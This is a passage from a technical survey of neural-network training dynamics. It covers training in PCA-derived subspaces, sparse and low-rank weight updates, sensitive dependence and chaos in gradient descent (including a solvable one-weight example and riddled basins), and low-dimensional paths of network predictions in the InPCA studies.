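Training needs fewer directions if they are chosen using an earlier training run. Li, Tan and colleagues extracted 15 principal components from the 30 checkpoints of their small residual network, returned to the original starting weights and trained again along those components only. Test accuracy was 85.2 per cent, compared with 83.8 per cent for ordinary training of all 78,330 parameters. Training in a random subspace of 7,982 dimensions had reached 58.4 per cent on the same task. The researchers also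 trained 11 larger architectures on CIFAR-100, using 40 directions for each. Most came within a percentage point or two of ordinary training, and some did better.

Forty directions found by PCA can be enough for training, even though training fails in the dominant subspace, which has about 10 dimensions. PCA picks the directions in which the weights have travelled furthest, whereas the dominant subspace consists of the directions with the steepest curvature, which dominate the gradient. In the valley, the weights travel along the floor, and the steep direction runs up the wall.

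So far, researchers can only partly identify the useful directions before training. The 40 directions came from the first 50 or 100 epochs of a run that normally takes 200, and training within them often matched the full run. For VGG11, a convolutional network with 28.5 million parameters, ordinary training reached 58.4 per cent accuracy after 50 epochs and 68.9 per cent after 200. Training in directions taken from those first 50 epochs reached 68.7 per cent. The early path therefore contains a good deal of information about where good solutions lie. But finding the directions still requires training the whole network for those epochs, which took over 80 per cent of the total time in a faster version of the method. Each restart also began from the same initial weights, so the experiments don't show that the directions would help a run with a new seed.

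A second way of choosing directions also requires a finished training run. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) calculates how a small change in each initial weight alters the final weights. Training worked when restricted to about 300 of the directions in which it shrinks such changes, or to about 1,000 of those in which it magnifies them. It needed about 4,000 directions from the set that the paper confusingly also calls the bulk, in which training leaves such changes almost untouched.

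### Low-rank changes and sparse changes

One can also ignore the path and compare only the weights before and after training. Subtracting the initial weight matrix from the final one gives the update, which can be simple in two ways. It can have low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few basic rows, or it can be sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. Neither property implies the other. A matrix filled with ones has rank 1 but no zeros, while a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with ones along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere is 99.9 per cent zeros but has the highest possible rank.

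Several measurements of pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text from scratch, are of the weights themselves rather than the update. *Logic Before Language* (2026) tracks the stable rank of attention matrices. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, and it is low when one direction dominates. It fell sharply early in training and then levelled off. It started lower in models that had first been trained on artificial symbolic data, so its course depends on the model's earlier training.

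*Learning to Read Out* (2026) studies the matrix that turns a model's internal state into scores for the next text fragment. A single 256-dimensional subspace, fitted to this matrix across many checkpoints, explained 41 per cent of the variance in a model with 160 million parameters and 23 per cent in one with a billion. Sparse dictionaries, which describe each fragment using a few entries from a larger shared set, explained 92 and 86 per cent. The comparison doesn't give the two methods equal budgets, but it suggests that the matrix is better described by a few directions for each fragment than by a few directions overall.

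Most work on sparsity concerns the stage after pre-training, when developers adjust a language model by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on example answers, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning does not change all the weights, even when it is free to do so. In *The Path Not Taken* (2025), supervised fine-tuning typically left 0.6 to 18.8 per cent of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent unchanged.

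*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) traces most of the sparsity in reinforcement learning's weight updates to rounding. It finds that the gradients are dense, so training is not working on only a small set of weights. The models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. Reinforcement learning commonly uses learning rates of around 0.000003, so the stored value would move only after about 26 steps of that size in the same direction. Many systems keep a more precise 32-bit copy in which the small steps accumulate, and in that copy the weights that look unchanged in bfloat16 do change. The paper also cites an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the sparsity vanished when training used 32-bit numbers throughout.

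Rounding may not be the only cause of the sparsity. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) relays an account in which the structure of the pre-trained model and limits on how far reinforcement learning may move it also contribute. Whatever the cause, engineers can use the sparsity to send only the changed weights between machines without losing information. But it is limited evidence about learning, because it depends heavily on the number format and the learning rate.

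Two papers seem to disagree about the rank of reinforcement learning updates, but both can be right. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports sparse updates of nearly full rank. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the updates are low-rank yet effective, and examines how models perform with only the rank-1 part of the update. Rank in the strict sense counts every independent direction, however faint, so a matrix can have full rank even when one direction accounts for most of its effect. Rounding can also raise the rank, because deleting scattered entries from a rank-1 matrix usually leaves one of much higher rank. Rank therefore means little without the size of the directions it counts and their effect on the model's answers.

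### What a few directions can predict

Training inside a subspace is arguably the most faithful summary, because the resulting networks are nearly as accurate as ordinary ones, although they may make different mistakes. The dominant subspace captures most of the gradient but accounts for almost none of the training progress. PCA and low-rank updates can preserve much of a network's performance, but capturing a large share of the variance doesn't guarantee this, so researchers have to test the reduced network. A sparse update recovers the stored weights exactly, so it is a compact record of the change rather than a summary of it.

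Closure is harder to achieve. If training took place in 40 fixed directions, the 40 coordinates would determine the network, so they would be closed in the same formal sense as the full list of weights. But calculating the next step would still require reconstructing all the weights, 28.5 million in a network like VGG11, and computing the gradient. The coordinates would follow no simpler law than the weights do, so predicting the effect of a different learning rate would still require a new run. PCA of a finished run doesn't provide even formal closure, because the components depend on later checkpoints. The dominant subspace persists, but the gradient's direction within it appears random. The rank or sparsity of a finished update doesn't by itself give a rule for how the weights changed during training.

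The general patterns transfer between networks better than the specific directions do. Alignment with the dominant subspace appears in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and in transformers. Among 20 fully connected networks for digits, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33 while the number of parameters varied by a factor of 24. The intrinsic dimension did not carry over to other tasks, and shuffling the pixels of the digits raised it from 290 to 1,400 for the convolutional network. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compares pairs of language models after reinforcement learning and finds that their updates in the same layer are almost at right angles, whereas supervised fine-tuning tends to move models along shared directions. Runs with different seeds order their neurons arbitrarily, which is enough on its own to make the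 directions differ.

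## Sensitive dependence and chaos in training

Runs with different seeds may learn different functions, besides ordering their neurons differently, and researchers often attribute this to chaos. That would make training hard to summarize compactly, because differences too small to record would decide how a run turns out. But people use "chaotic" to mean several different things, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

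### Noise, sensitivity and chaos

Two runs of the same training script can differ because they process minibatches in a different order, or because the hardware adds the same numbers in a different order and rounds the sum differently. Such noise would make the results differ slightly even if training damped every disturbance.

Sensitive dependence is a property of the training rule itself. To look for it, one holds the noise fixed, so that two networks receive exactly the same minibatches and differ only in their weights at some moment. Training is sensitive if a tiny difference at that moment grows into a large one. In the classic case the growth is exponential,

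δ(t) ≈ δ(0)e^(λt),

where δ(t) is the distance between the two networks after t steps and λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If λ is positive, the distance grows on average by the factor e^λ at every step, until it is about as large as the region in which the networks move. If λ is zero, the distance can still grow, but more slowly, for example in proportion to t. The exact definition takes an infinitely small difference and an infinitely long run. Real runs end, so researchers estimate λ over a limited stretch of training.

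*Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent* (2020) points out that a positive exponent is not enough for chaos in the strict sense. The rule x → 2x doubles every difference, yet it is easy to predict because every run heads off to infinity. In a chaotic system the motion stays within bounds, so runs that separate have to fold back and mix. Gradient flow can't do this because the loss falls at every moment until the network stops changing, so the network can never return to weights it has left. Gradient descent with finite steps can overshoot and raise the loss, which makes strict chaos possible.

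Even without chaos, the final function can depend on the training path. If you release a ball near a mountain ridge, shifting its starting point by a millimetre may change which valley it ends up in, but after a few seconds a small push no longer matters.

The curvature of the loss determines whether a small difference in weights between two training runs grows. Along a direction with curvature h, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh. On a ridge, h is negative, so the difference grows. If η = 0.1 and h = −1, the factor is 1.1, and 100 steps enlarge the difference almost 14,000 times. Positive curvature shrinks the difference unless h exceeds 2/η, in which case each step overshoots so far that the difference grows.

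### Copying a network and changing one weight

In 2020, Frankle and colleagues and Fort and colleagues trained a network for a while, then continued training two copies of it with different minibatch orders and different random alterations of the images. Afterwards they measured the loss barrier, which is the rise in loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Copies that separated near the start of training ended up with a barrier between them, but those that separated after the first few epochs had none, which is known as linear mode connectivity. Because the copies kept receiving different noise until the end, we can't tell from these experiments how much of the divergence came from the noise and how much from the way training amplifies it.

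In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network up to some step, copied it, and made one small change to the copy's weights. They then trained both networks to the end with the same minibatches, the same image alterations and deterministic arithmetic. Without the change, the two networks ended up identical, so any difference between them was due to that change.

They made the change either by adding the gradient from an extra minibatch, which points in a direction that training might well have taken anyway, or by adding random numbers drawn in the same way as the initial weights, which spreads the change over all directions. They scaled both relative to the size of the initial weights.

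Most of the experiments used ResNet-20, a residual network of 20 layers, on CIFAR-10. When the group changed the weights at the start of training by 0.01 per cent of their initial size, the changed and unchanged networks finished with a large barrier between them. The group then applied a change of the same relative size to fewer and fewer weights, and found that changing a single weight was enough. This change is smaller than the rounding noise of ordinary hardware, so on most machines two runs with the same setup would separate even without a deliberate change.

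The sensitivity fades quickly. The same changes produced much lower barriers when the group made them 0.5 per cent of the way through training, about 125 steps into a run of 25,000. A falling learning rate can't be the reason, because the learning rate was still rising then and only reached its full value after 2 per cent of the run. Halfway through, only a change of 10 per cent of the initial size still caused a barrier. The direction of a change mattered late in training but hardly at the start, when both kinds of change led to high barriers.

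Kwok and colleagues tested whether the two networks differ only in the order of their neurons. They reordered the neurons of one network to match the other, and the barriers did not shrink, although the same kind of alignment does lower barriers between networks that start from different random weights. They conclude that the networks probably differ in function. They can't rule out that a better ordering exists, but two other results support their conclusion. Pairs with higher barriers also had less similar signals in their last block of layers, by a measure that ignores the order of the neurons. And while averaging the outputs of two copies of the same function would not improve accuracy, averaging the outputs of the two networks gave better test accuracy when those signals were less similar.

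Some training recipes were more stable than others. Using a shallower, wider network with about the same number of parameters lowered the barriers, and so did raising the learning rate ten times more slowly. Combining the two lowered the barriers further but did not remove them. Adam made training less stable. The paper contradicts itself on two other choices. Its main text reports that larger minibatches increase stability and weight decay reduces it, while its appendix reports the reverse of both.

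### Fine-tuning from a trained network

Pre-trained networks should be past their sensitive period, and image models mostly were. Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. After full pre-training, changes of up to 1 per cent of the initial size produced no measurable barrier.

Fine-tuning is still sensitive in weight space. The smallest change, 0.001 per cent at the start of fine-tuning, left the two networks 39.4 units apart at the end, almost as far as the 40.4 units that followed a change 1,000 times as large. But both networks stayed in the same low-loss region.

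Results for language models were mixed. The group fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer language model, from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of the five tasks, both of which involve judging whether one text follows from or answers another, the longest-trained checkpoint had the highest barriers. Longer pre-training also reduced stability in OLMo, a billion-parameter model fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. As in the image models, changes made earlier in fine-tuning still did more damage than later ones. Kwok and colleagues speculate that the model becomes brittle when it overfits its pre-training data. They averaged only two runs for each fine-tuning result, so the comparison between checkpoints needs repeating, but it already counts against a simple rule that training becomes more stable the longer it lasts.

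For ResNet-20, a larger final distance between weights reliably went with a higher barrier, but for BERT there was little or no correlation. This distance is therefore a poor general measure of a disturbance's effect.

### How fast the runs separate

If training obeyed the exponential law, the logarithm of the distance would rise along a straight line, and a pair that started 1,000 times further apart than another would stay 1,000 times further apart until the growth reached its limit. Kwok and colleagues plotted the distances and barriers for ResNet-20 throughout training. Neither grew exponentially, and the curves for changes of very different sizes were almost indistinguishable. The butterfly effect in the paper's title is therefore sensitive dependence, and Kwok and colleagues use "chaotic" loosely when they describe early training. The plots don't exclude a short exponential burst at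 the very beginning, which would be hard to see in curves that cover 25,000 steps.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, used the same design with a change of size 10⁻⁷. They trained VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and varied when they made the change and when they compared the networks. For VGG-16, a barrier appeared only if they made the change before about step 2,500 and compared the networks after that step. The two networks also gave different answers on many test images. Around the same step, the path through weight space changed direction. For ResNet-20, the turning point came between steps 100 and 500, which fits the rapid drop that Kwok and colleagues observed. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the turn in the path marks the end of a chaotic phase, but they again measured how sensitive the outcome is, not an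 exponential rate.

The learning rate probably explains why some groups find that nearby networks separate exponentially and others don't. In *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024) trained an 83-parameter network to tell three species of iris apart. They used the whole training set at every step, so there was no minibatch noise. At a learning rate of 0.01, networks that started about 10⁻⁸ apart in each weight separated slowly. The distance between them rose, fell and rose again, with no exponential phase, even when the initial differences were as small as 10⁻¹⁴. The loss curves of the neighbouring networks coincided throughout.

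At a learning rate of 1, the distance usually grew exponentially during the first couple of hundred steps. The average exponent was about 0.33, or 39 per cent growth per step. At that rate, the distance would grow a hundred-million-fold in 56 steps. Danovski and colleagues excluded roughly a tenth of the starting points from this average because the growth was too slow or did not fit an exponential. The loss was bumpy but still came close to zero. At a learning rate of 5, the network hardly learned at all, and its loss alternated between nearly regular and erratic stretches. In a network with about 50,000 weights trained on handwritten digits, the distance also grew exponentially early in training at intermediate learning rates, including some at which the loss fell smoothly.

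Jiménez-González (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, extends this work to deeper networks and convolutional ones, and finds positive exponents in a range of large learning rates where training is also fastest. This chaos is transient because the networks separate exponentially for a while and then settle, whereas chaos in the strict sense continues indefinitely.

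Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf (2022), in *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD*, make a stronger claim. They trained small networks so that they could calculate the full Hessian at every step, and removed from each update every direction in which small differences would grow. Learning then stalled at a much lower accuracy. Almost all the removed directions had negative curvature. Removing the directions of positive curvature instead did little harm, even though most of the gradient lay along them. This agrees with Song and colleagues' finding that the network makes little progress along its sharpest directions.

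The experiment is good evidence that training needs directions of negative curvature, but it does not show that training needs chaos. On a ridge with loss −½x², gradient descent moves the network downhill and drives neighbouring networks apart exponentially, yet the motion is not chaotic. The same curvature causes both effects, so removing one removes the other. Herrmann and colleagues state that they use "chaotic" to mean sensitive to initial conditions, and that a rigorous definition would also require the motion to be bounded.

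Their measurements over whole runs are consistent with a short sensitive phase. The exponents began above zero and fell towards zero. After that, the distance between two networks grew roughly as √(αt² + βt), with constants α and β fitted to the data. The αt² term describes two networks moving steadily apart, and the βt term describes a random walk. The formula fit the distances for an initial difference of 0.1, but smaller initial differences led to more random behaviour, which the group attributes to numerical error.

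### An exactly solvable chaotic run

Suppose that some training runs are chaotic in the strict sense. Does it follow that they have no compact summary? The argument would be that a summary has to predict its own future, and that nobody can predict a chaotic system for long. A model with a single weight x is enough to test it. Let the loss be

L(x) = ¼(x² − 1)²,

which has two minima, at x = 1 and x = −1, with a hump between them. The slope is x³ − x. With a learning rate of 2, one step of gradient descent is

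x → x − 2(x³ − x) = 3x − 2x³.

If x starts between −√2 and √2, it stays there, and we can write it as x = √2 cos θ. Since cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ, the step becomes

√2 cos θ → −√2 cos 3θ = √2 cos(3θ + π).

Each step triples the angle and adds half a turn. It therefore also triples any small error in the angle, and the Lyapunov exponent is ln 3, or about 1.10. A difference of 10⁻⁶ reaches order one after about 13 steps, because 3¹³ is about 1.6 million. Here are two runs that start a millionth apart:

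| Step | Start at 0.5 | Start at 0.500001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500000 | 0.500001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | −0.2147 | −0.2144 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.878 | 0.927 | 0.049 |
| 13 | −0.974 | 0.609 | 1.583 |

Measuring the starting point more precisely helps very little, because each extra decimal digit lets us predict only about two more steps. To know whether x is positive after 100 steps, we would need the starting point to about 48 digits, but computers usually store about 16.

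The average loss is nevertheless easy to predict. In terms of the angle, x² − 1 = cos 2θ, so the loss is ¼cos² 2θ. For almost every starting point, the angle spreads evenly around the circle over a long run, so the average of cos² 2θ is ½ and the average loss is 1/8. The exceptions, such as a start at exactly x = 1, have zero total length. The fluctuations of the loss around 1/8 are uncorrelated from one step to the next, so the average over n steps has a typical error of 0.088/√n, or about 0.003 after 1,000 steps. Over a long run, x also spends a quarter of its time above 1, a quarter below −1 and half in between.

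The loss even passes the test of closure. If we write u = 8L − 1, the tripling of the angle gives

u → 4u³ − 3u.

The current loss therefore determines the next loss exactly, although up to four values of x share the same loss. The loss is a closed summary of this chaotic system that discards information, but it is also chaotic, and a forecast of the loss at a particular step fails about as soon as a forecast of x. Even with a closed summary, we may not be able to measure the current values precisely enough to predict far ahead.

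A summary can also describe what this model would do at other learning rates, without the exact path of x. Hofmann works out the cases. At rates up to 1, x can settle in a minimum. Just above 1, it alternates between two values. From about 1.236 it cycles through four values, then eight, and so on as the rate rises. These doublings accumulate at about 1.302, where chaos begins. Above 2, the bounded interval breaks up, and runs that leave what remains of it escape to infinity.

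Similar equations appear in somewhat larger problems. *From Stability to Chaos* (2023) uses a cubic rule to describe the training loss of several quadratic regression models. The step size determines whether the loss settles, cycles or becomes chaotic. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) studies a two-variable problem and proves that gradient descent is chaotic in a strict sense on a particular line in the plane, again through the tripling rule.

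Chaos thus rules out long-range forecasts of exact states, such as the sign of a weight or the loss at a distant step. It doesn't rule out predicting the near future, averages over time, the share of runs or steps with a given property, or how all of these depend on the learning rate. The one-weight model shows that a chaotic system can still have a compact summary, but it doesn't prove that large networks have predictable averages. Finding out whether a particular average is predictable in a real network still requires experiments.

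### When nearby starts end in different places

The one-weight model is also easier to predict because almost every start has the same long-run behaviour. Training a real network can end in many different places, so a tiny change might permanently alter the final result. If a simple ridge separates two valleys, the outcome is uncertain only for starts close to the ridge, and better measurement shrinks that uncertain zone. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (Ly and Gong, 2025) describes a case where the starting points that lead to different results are mixed much more thoroughly. However closely one looks around any start that leads to one outcome, a set of starts with positive volume leads to others. Mathematicians call a region with this property riddled.

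To detect riddling, Ly and Gong measure the probability f(ε) that two starts within a distance ε of each other reach different destinations, and fit the law

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ.

The first experiment trained a network with four weights on eight examples at a learning rate of 2.7. Some runs moved chaotically on a plane where the two hidden neurons are identical, with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.12. Others ended on a different plane or escaped to infinity. For starting points off these planes, φ was about 0.08. If φ were 1, halving the distance between two starting points would halve the risk that they end differently. At 0.08, halving that risk requires shrinking the distance by a factor of nearly 5,800.

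Ly and Gong then trained VGG-12, a convolutional network, on handwritten digits with half of the labels replaced by noise. φ was zero to within 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude in ε. Training eliminates some neurons in this network's last hidden layer, and Ly and Gong defined a run's destination by which neurons were eliminated. They counted 1,772 destinations in one map of 65,025 starting points. Even when two starting points differed only in the last stored bit of the weights, their destinations differed in about 48 per cent of cases.

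No finite experiment can establish that the mixing continues at every scale, and the paper describes its results for deep networks as consistent with riddling rather than as proof of it. The example is unusual because its labels are noisy, but the paper reports the same qualitative pattern for clean labels and several other architectures. A smaller learning rate made the outcomes reproducible, but the networks fitted their training data less well.

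Small differences at the start of training affect the function a network learns less than they affect which neurons vanish. The VGG-12 networks from neighbouring starting points disagreed on about 2.9 per cent of inputs. Reducing the initial difference didn't reduce the disagreement, so the final function depends on details that nobody can control in practice. But anyone could have predicted the agreement on the other 97 per cent or so without knowing which neurons would vanish.

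Run-to-run differences may matter even less for overall accuracy. Jordan's 2023 paper *Calibrated Chaos* compared repeated runs of standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy on the test set varied noticeably between runs, but Jordan estimated that accuracy on the whole population of images behind the test set hardly varied. A run's high score on one test set is therefore mostly due to luck with those images, and the run would have little advantage on a fresh set.

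For a task with two classes, a short calculation gives the size of this luck. Take all the images that a share q of the runs label "cat", and suppose that a share q of those images really are cats, a property known as calibration. A run then gets such an image wrong with probability 2q(1 − q), while the variance from run to run in whether a given image is right is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. If errors on different images are also independent, the variance of the accuracy on n test images is

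error rate/(2n).

With 10,000 images and an error rate of 6 per cent, the standard deviation of scores across repeated runs is about 0.17 percentage points. Jordan found that calibration and independence hold approximately in standard training, though they aren't guaranteed for every task. Where they hold, one can predict the spread of scores from the error rate without following any training trajectory. But one may have to train the network from a particular seed to find out whether it will mistake a particular borderline image of a cat for a dog.

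## The path of a network's predictions

In Ly and Gong's experiments, predictions varied much less between runs than the surviving neurons did, so predictions may be easier to summarise than weights. Predictions also stay the same when neurons are reordered or rescaled, and researchers can use them to compare a transformer with a fully connected network, even though the two networks' weights have no axes in common.

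In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) represented a network by the probability it gives to each possible label for each image in a fixed set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10 classes, which makes 500,000 probabilities. The ten for each image add up to 1, so 450,000 of them can vary independently. A network at any moment of training is then one point in a prediction space with 450,000 dimensions. The smallest network in the study has only about 300,000 weights, so its predictions are a more compact description than its weights only if training stays within a small part of this space.

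### Measuring distance and progress

Two points in prediction space serve as landmarks. At "ignorance", every label has the same probability for every image. At "truth", the correct label always has probability 1. Training usually starts near ignorance and, if it goes well, ends near truth.

Mao and colleagues measured the distance between two networks with the Bhattacharyya distance,

d = −(1/N) Σₙ ln Σ_c √(pₙ(c) qₙ(c)),

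where N is the number of images, and pₙ(c) and qₙ(c) are the probabilities that the two networks give to label c for image n. If the networks agree exactly, the inner sum is 1 for every image and the distance is zero. If one network always divides its probability equally between two labels and the other divides it 80 to 20, the distance is about 0.05. From ignorance to truth it is ½ ln 10, or about 1.15. The distance from any network to truth is half its cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

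The formula takes the logarithm of each image's inner sum and then averages over the images. The Hellinger distance, another common measure, multiplies the inner sums together, so with many images even nearly identical networks can appear far apart. Suppose the inner sum for two networks is 0.999 on each of 50,000 images. The product is about 10⁻²², which puts their Hellinger distance close to its maximum, while their Bhattacharyya distance is 0.001.

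Networks also learn at different speeds, so comparing them after equal numbers of steps would make a fast run and a slow run look different even if they passed through the same points. The group therefore compared networks at equal "progress". They measured progress by finding the point nearest to each network on the shortest path from ignorance to truth and recording how far along the path that point lay, from 0 to 1. Progress was closely related to training error across the study (R² = 0.95), but a network that was certain of every answer and wrong on two-thirds of CIFAR-10 would still have a progress of 1.

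Finally, they calculated the distance between every pair of checkpoints and looked for coordinates that would reproduce the table of distances. Their method, intensive principal component analysis (InPCA), resembles ordinary PCA, except that differences along some coordinates reduce the distance between two points instead of increasing it. Without such coordinates, it isn't always possible to reproduce Bhattacharyya distances. One coordinate per checkpoint is enough to reproduce the table exactly. The "explained stress" is the share of the table that the first few coordinates reproduce.

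### Thousands of runs on similar paths

The group trained six networks on CIFAR-10: a fully connected one, two convolutional ones, a small and a large residual network, and a transformer. They varied the optimiser, minibatch size, weight decay, image alterations and seed. Of 3,120 planned runs, 2,296 trained well enough to include. A smaller experiment on ImageNet used two residual networks and a transformer.

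| Predictions | Runs | Checkpoints | Stress explained by 3 dimensions | By 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 2,296 | 151,407 | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 2,296 | 151,407 | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet, training images | 13 | 792 | 84% | 96% |

Architecture separated the paths most clearly. Convolutional and residual networks formed one cluster, and fully connected networks and transformers formed another. The optimiser and minibatch size had the next largest effect, and weight decay made little difference. The large residual network, with 43.9 million weights, followed nearly the same path as the small one but made more progress in the same number of steps.

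Runs that differed only in their initial weights stayed close together, typically at a Bhattacharyya distance of about 0.05 from their average at the same progress, compared with 1.15 between ignorance and truth. InPCA treats this distance as the square of a length, so in the embedding the deviation is about a fifth as long as the straight line from ignorance to truth. Runs that follow "the same path" can therefore still differ visibly.

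Some runs temporarily left the common path. About 1,500 checkpoints from 370 runs were no more accurate than guessing, although their predicted probabilities were not uniform. More than half of the runs that strayed furthest later reached zero training error.

### How much of the low dimension is built in?

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed that a single random walk looks low-dimensional in ordinary PCA, so these percentages should also be compared with those for random walks. Independent random walks each move in their own directions, so if 2,296 of them started from one point in a very high-dimensional space, 50 dimensions would explain only about 1 per cent of the stress. The CIFAR-10 result is far above this. The ImageNet experiment had only 13 runs, however, and 50 dimensions would explain about 98 per cent of the stress for 13 independent random walks. The 96 per cent in the table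 is therefore no evidence of shared structure, but the 84 per cent for three dimensions is, because three dimensions would explain only about 13 per cent for the random walks.

Different training runs share a low-dimensional structure only in their predictions, while their weights behave more like the independent walks. When Mao and colleagues applied PCA to the weights from runs that used the same recipe but different initial weights, the share of variance in the leading components fell as they added runs.

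The shared start and goal still explain part of this low-dimensional structure, because every successful run goes from near ignorance to near truth, which produces one common direction whatever happens in between. A three-dimensional embedding built from just four points reproduced the distances about as well: ignorance, truth, an average of networks early in training and an average of networks late in training. So the three dimensions seem to describe the line from ignorance to truth and how the usual path bends away from it.

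Test images are a better check because the networks' predictions on them do not all end at the same point. Some well-trained networks finished as far as 0.58 from truth on test images, but at most 0.02 on training images. Three dimensions still explained 63 per cent of the stress on test images. Networks with the same architecture also tended to make the same mistakes.

To remove the shared starting point, the group first trained a convolutional network on random labels for CIFAR-10, using three random labellings and ten sets of initial weights, and then switched to the correct labels. The direct path from a random labelling to truth stays at least 0.83 away from ignorance, but the networks came back to within 0.1 to 0.5 of it. Most came within 0.15 of networks that had started normally, usually within three epochs. On test images, the networks later left the usual path and finished with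 higher error, so training on random labels had a lasting effect that was not visible on the training images.

Experiments on artificial data also suggest that the starting point matters. The group trained student networks to copy the labels of a randomly chosen network, with inputs drawn either equally from all directions or mostly from a few. When the students started near ignorance, their paths were low-dimensional for both kinds of input, though the paper gives the stress explained by ten dimensions as 87 per cent in one place and 99 per cent in another. When they started from scattered points, their paths merged quickly only for the inputs concentrated in a few directions. Even with those inputs, the 200 networks in one experiment did not form a low-dimensional set at the start or 0.5 per cent of the way through training. A few coordinates can therefore describe the movement that the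 runs share but miss many of the differences between networks at a given moment.

Comparing networks at equal progress rather than at equal training time discards the speed of learning, which is one of the main things that architecture size changes. It does not force the networks onto one path, since the shortest path remains far from all the trained networks when compared in the same way. One can place a new checkpoint in the embedding by its distances to the old ones, so its coordinates can be computed before the run ends. But the embedding provides no rule for the next position, and the 2023 study does not test the coordinates for closure.

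The finding that networks follow a common path depends more on the choice of distance than the finding that their paths are low-dimensional. Ordinary PCA of the probabilities also finds a low dimension, with three components capturing 91 per cent of the variance on training images. But in this analysis the architectures follow markedly different paths, and the shortest path is no longer far from all of them. Similarly, Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that the apparent convergence of different networks' internal representations depends on the similarity measure.

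### A linear model that gives the path

In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) use a linear model they can solve to trace the low dimension to the task. The model, ŷ = w·x, predicts one number instead of class probabilities. They train it by gradient descent on the squared error over n examples, and it has more than n weights.

Let r(t) be the list of errors on the training examples at step t. A gradient step changes the weights by a combination of the inputs, weighted by the errors, and this changes the predictions in turn. The result is

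r(t+1) = (I − ηK)r(t),

where I is the identity matrix and K contains the dot product of every pair of inputs, divided by n. The current errors determine all later errors without any reference to the weights. In this model, the predictions on the training set pass the test of closure exactly, though there are still n of them.

In the direction of an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. Large eigenvalues therefore correspond to fast learning, the basis of the mode-by-mode picture of linear networks. The paper assumes that the eigenvalues fall geometrically,

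λᵢ = e^(−c(i−1)),

with a constant c that sets how steeply they fall. It calls such data "sloppy", and shows that eigenvalues computed from images, text and bird sounds fall off steeply as well. Take c = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.5. After 100 steps, the error in the first direction has practically vanished, the tenth direction has lost 43 per cent of its error, and the twentieth has lost only 0.4 per cent. Most of the later directions have hardly begun to contribute to the path.

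The paper next considers many runs with random initial weights and works out the PCA matrix for all their errors at all steps up to T. The matrix splits into three parts:

- One part comes from the correct outputs and is common to all the runs. Its eigenvalues fall quickly, and it usually dominates the first few components.
- Another comes from the random initial weights. It dominates the later components and grows with the length of training, because the slower directions have more time to move.
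- The last part corrects for the average error. It has a single non-zero eigenvalue, which fades in long runs.

For the first part, the paper proves that the eigenvalue number 1 + 2i is at most 4ρ^(−2i) times the largest one, where

ρ = exp(π² / (2 ln(8λ₁/λₙ − 4))).

With 50 examples and c = 0.2, this bound limits the eleventh eigenvalue to about 6 per cent of the first. In the paper's experiments, the eigenvalues typically fell about twice as fast as the bound requires.

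The number of dimensions therefore depends on how steeply the data's eigenvalues fall, how large the true weights are relative to the initial ones, and how long training lasts. When the typical true weight was at least about nine times the typical initial weight, three dimensions were enough to capture 95 per cent of the variance over the whole range the paper examined. With larger initial weights and eigenvalues that fell less steeply, the paths needed many more dimensions.

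The same equation shows that low-dimensional paths do not always require sloppy data. If all the eigenvalues were equal, every error would shrink at the same rate and each run would go straight to the goal, so runs with a common start would follow the same line. Differences in learning speed bend the path and can add dimensions, but sloppy data keep most of the extra directions from mattering during a limited run. This fits the 2023 result that students starting near ignorance had low-dimensional paths for both kinds of artificial data.

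The linear analysis offers a plausible cause for the low dimension in deep networks, but it does not yet give a law for their paths. Mao and colleagues built an embedding from linear classifiers alone, some using raw pixels and others using fixed image features. When they added deep networks to it, the embedding preserved many of the distances between them, but not as well as one built from the deep networks. The theory also covers kernel machines, which are nonlinear in their inputs but keep K fixed during training. In an ordinary deep network, K depends on the weights and can change during training, so the current predictions alone no longer determine the next ones.

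### Which examples come first

The usual path bends away from the shortest one because networks don't learn all images at the same rate. Mao and colleagues suggest that many networks learn the same easy images first and the same difficult ones last. If so, a ranking of the images by difficulty could summarise training.

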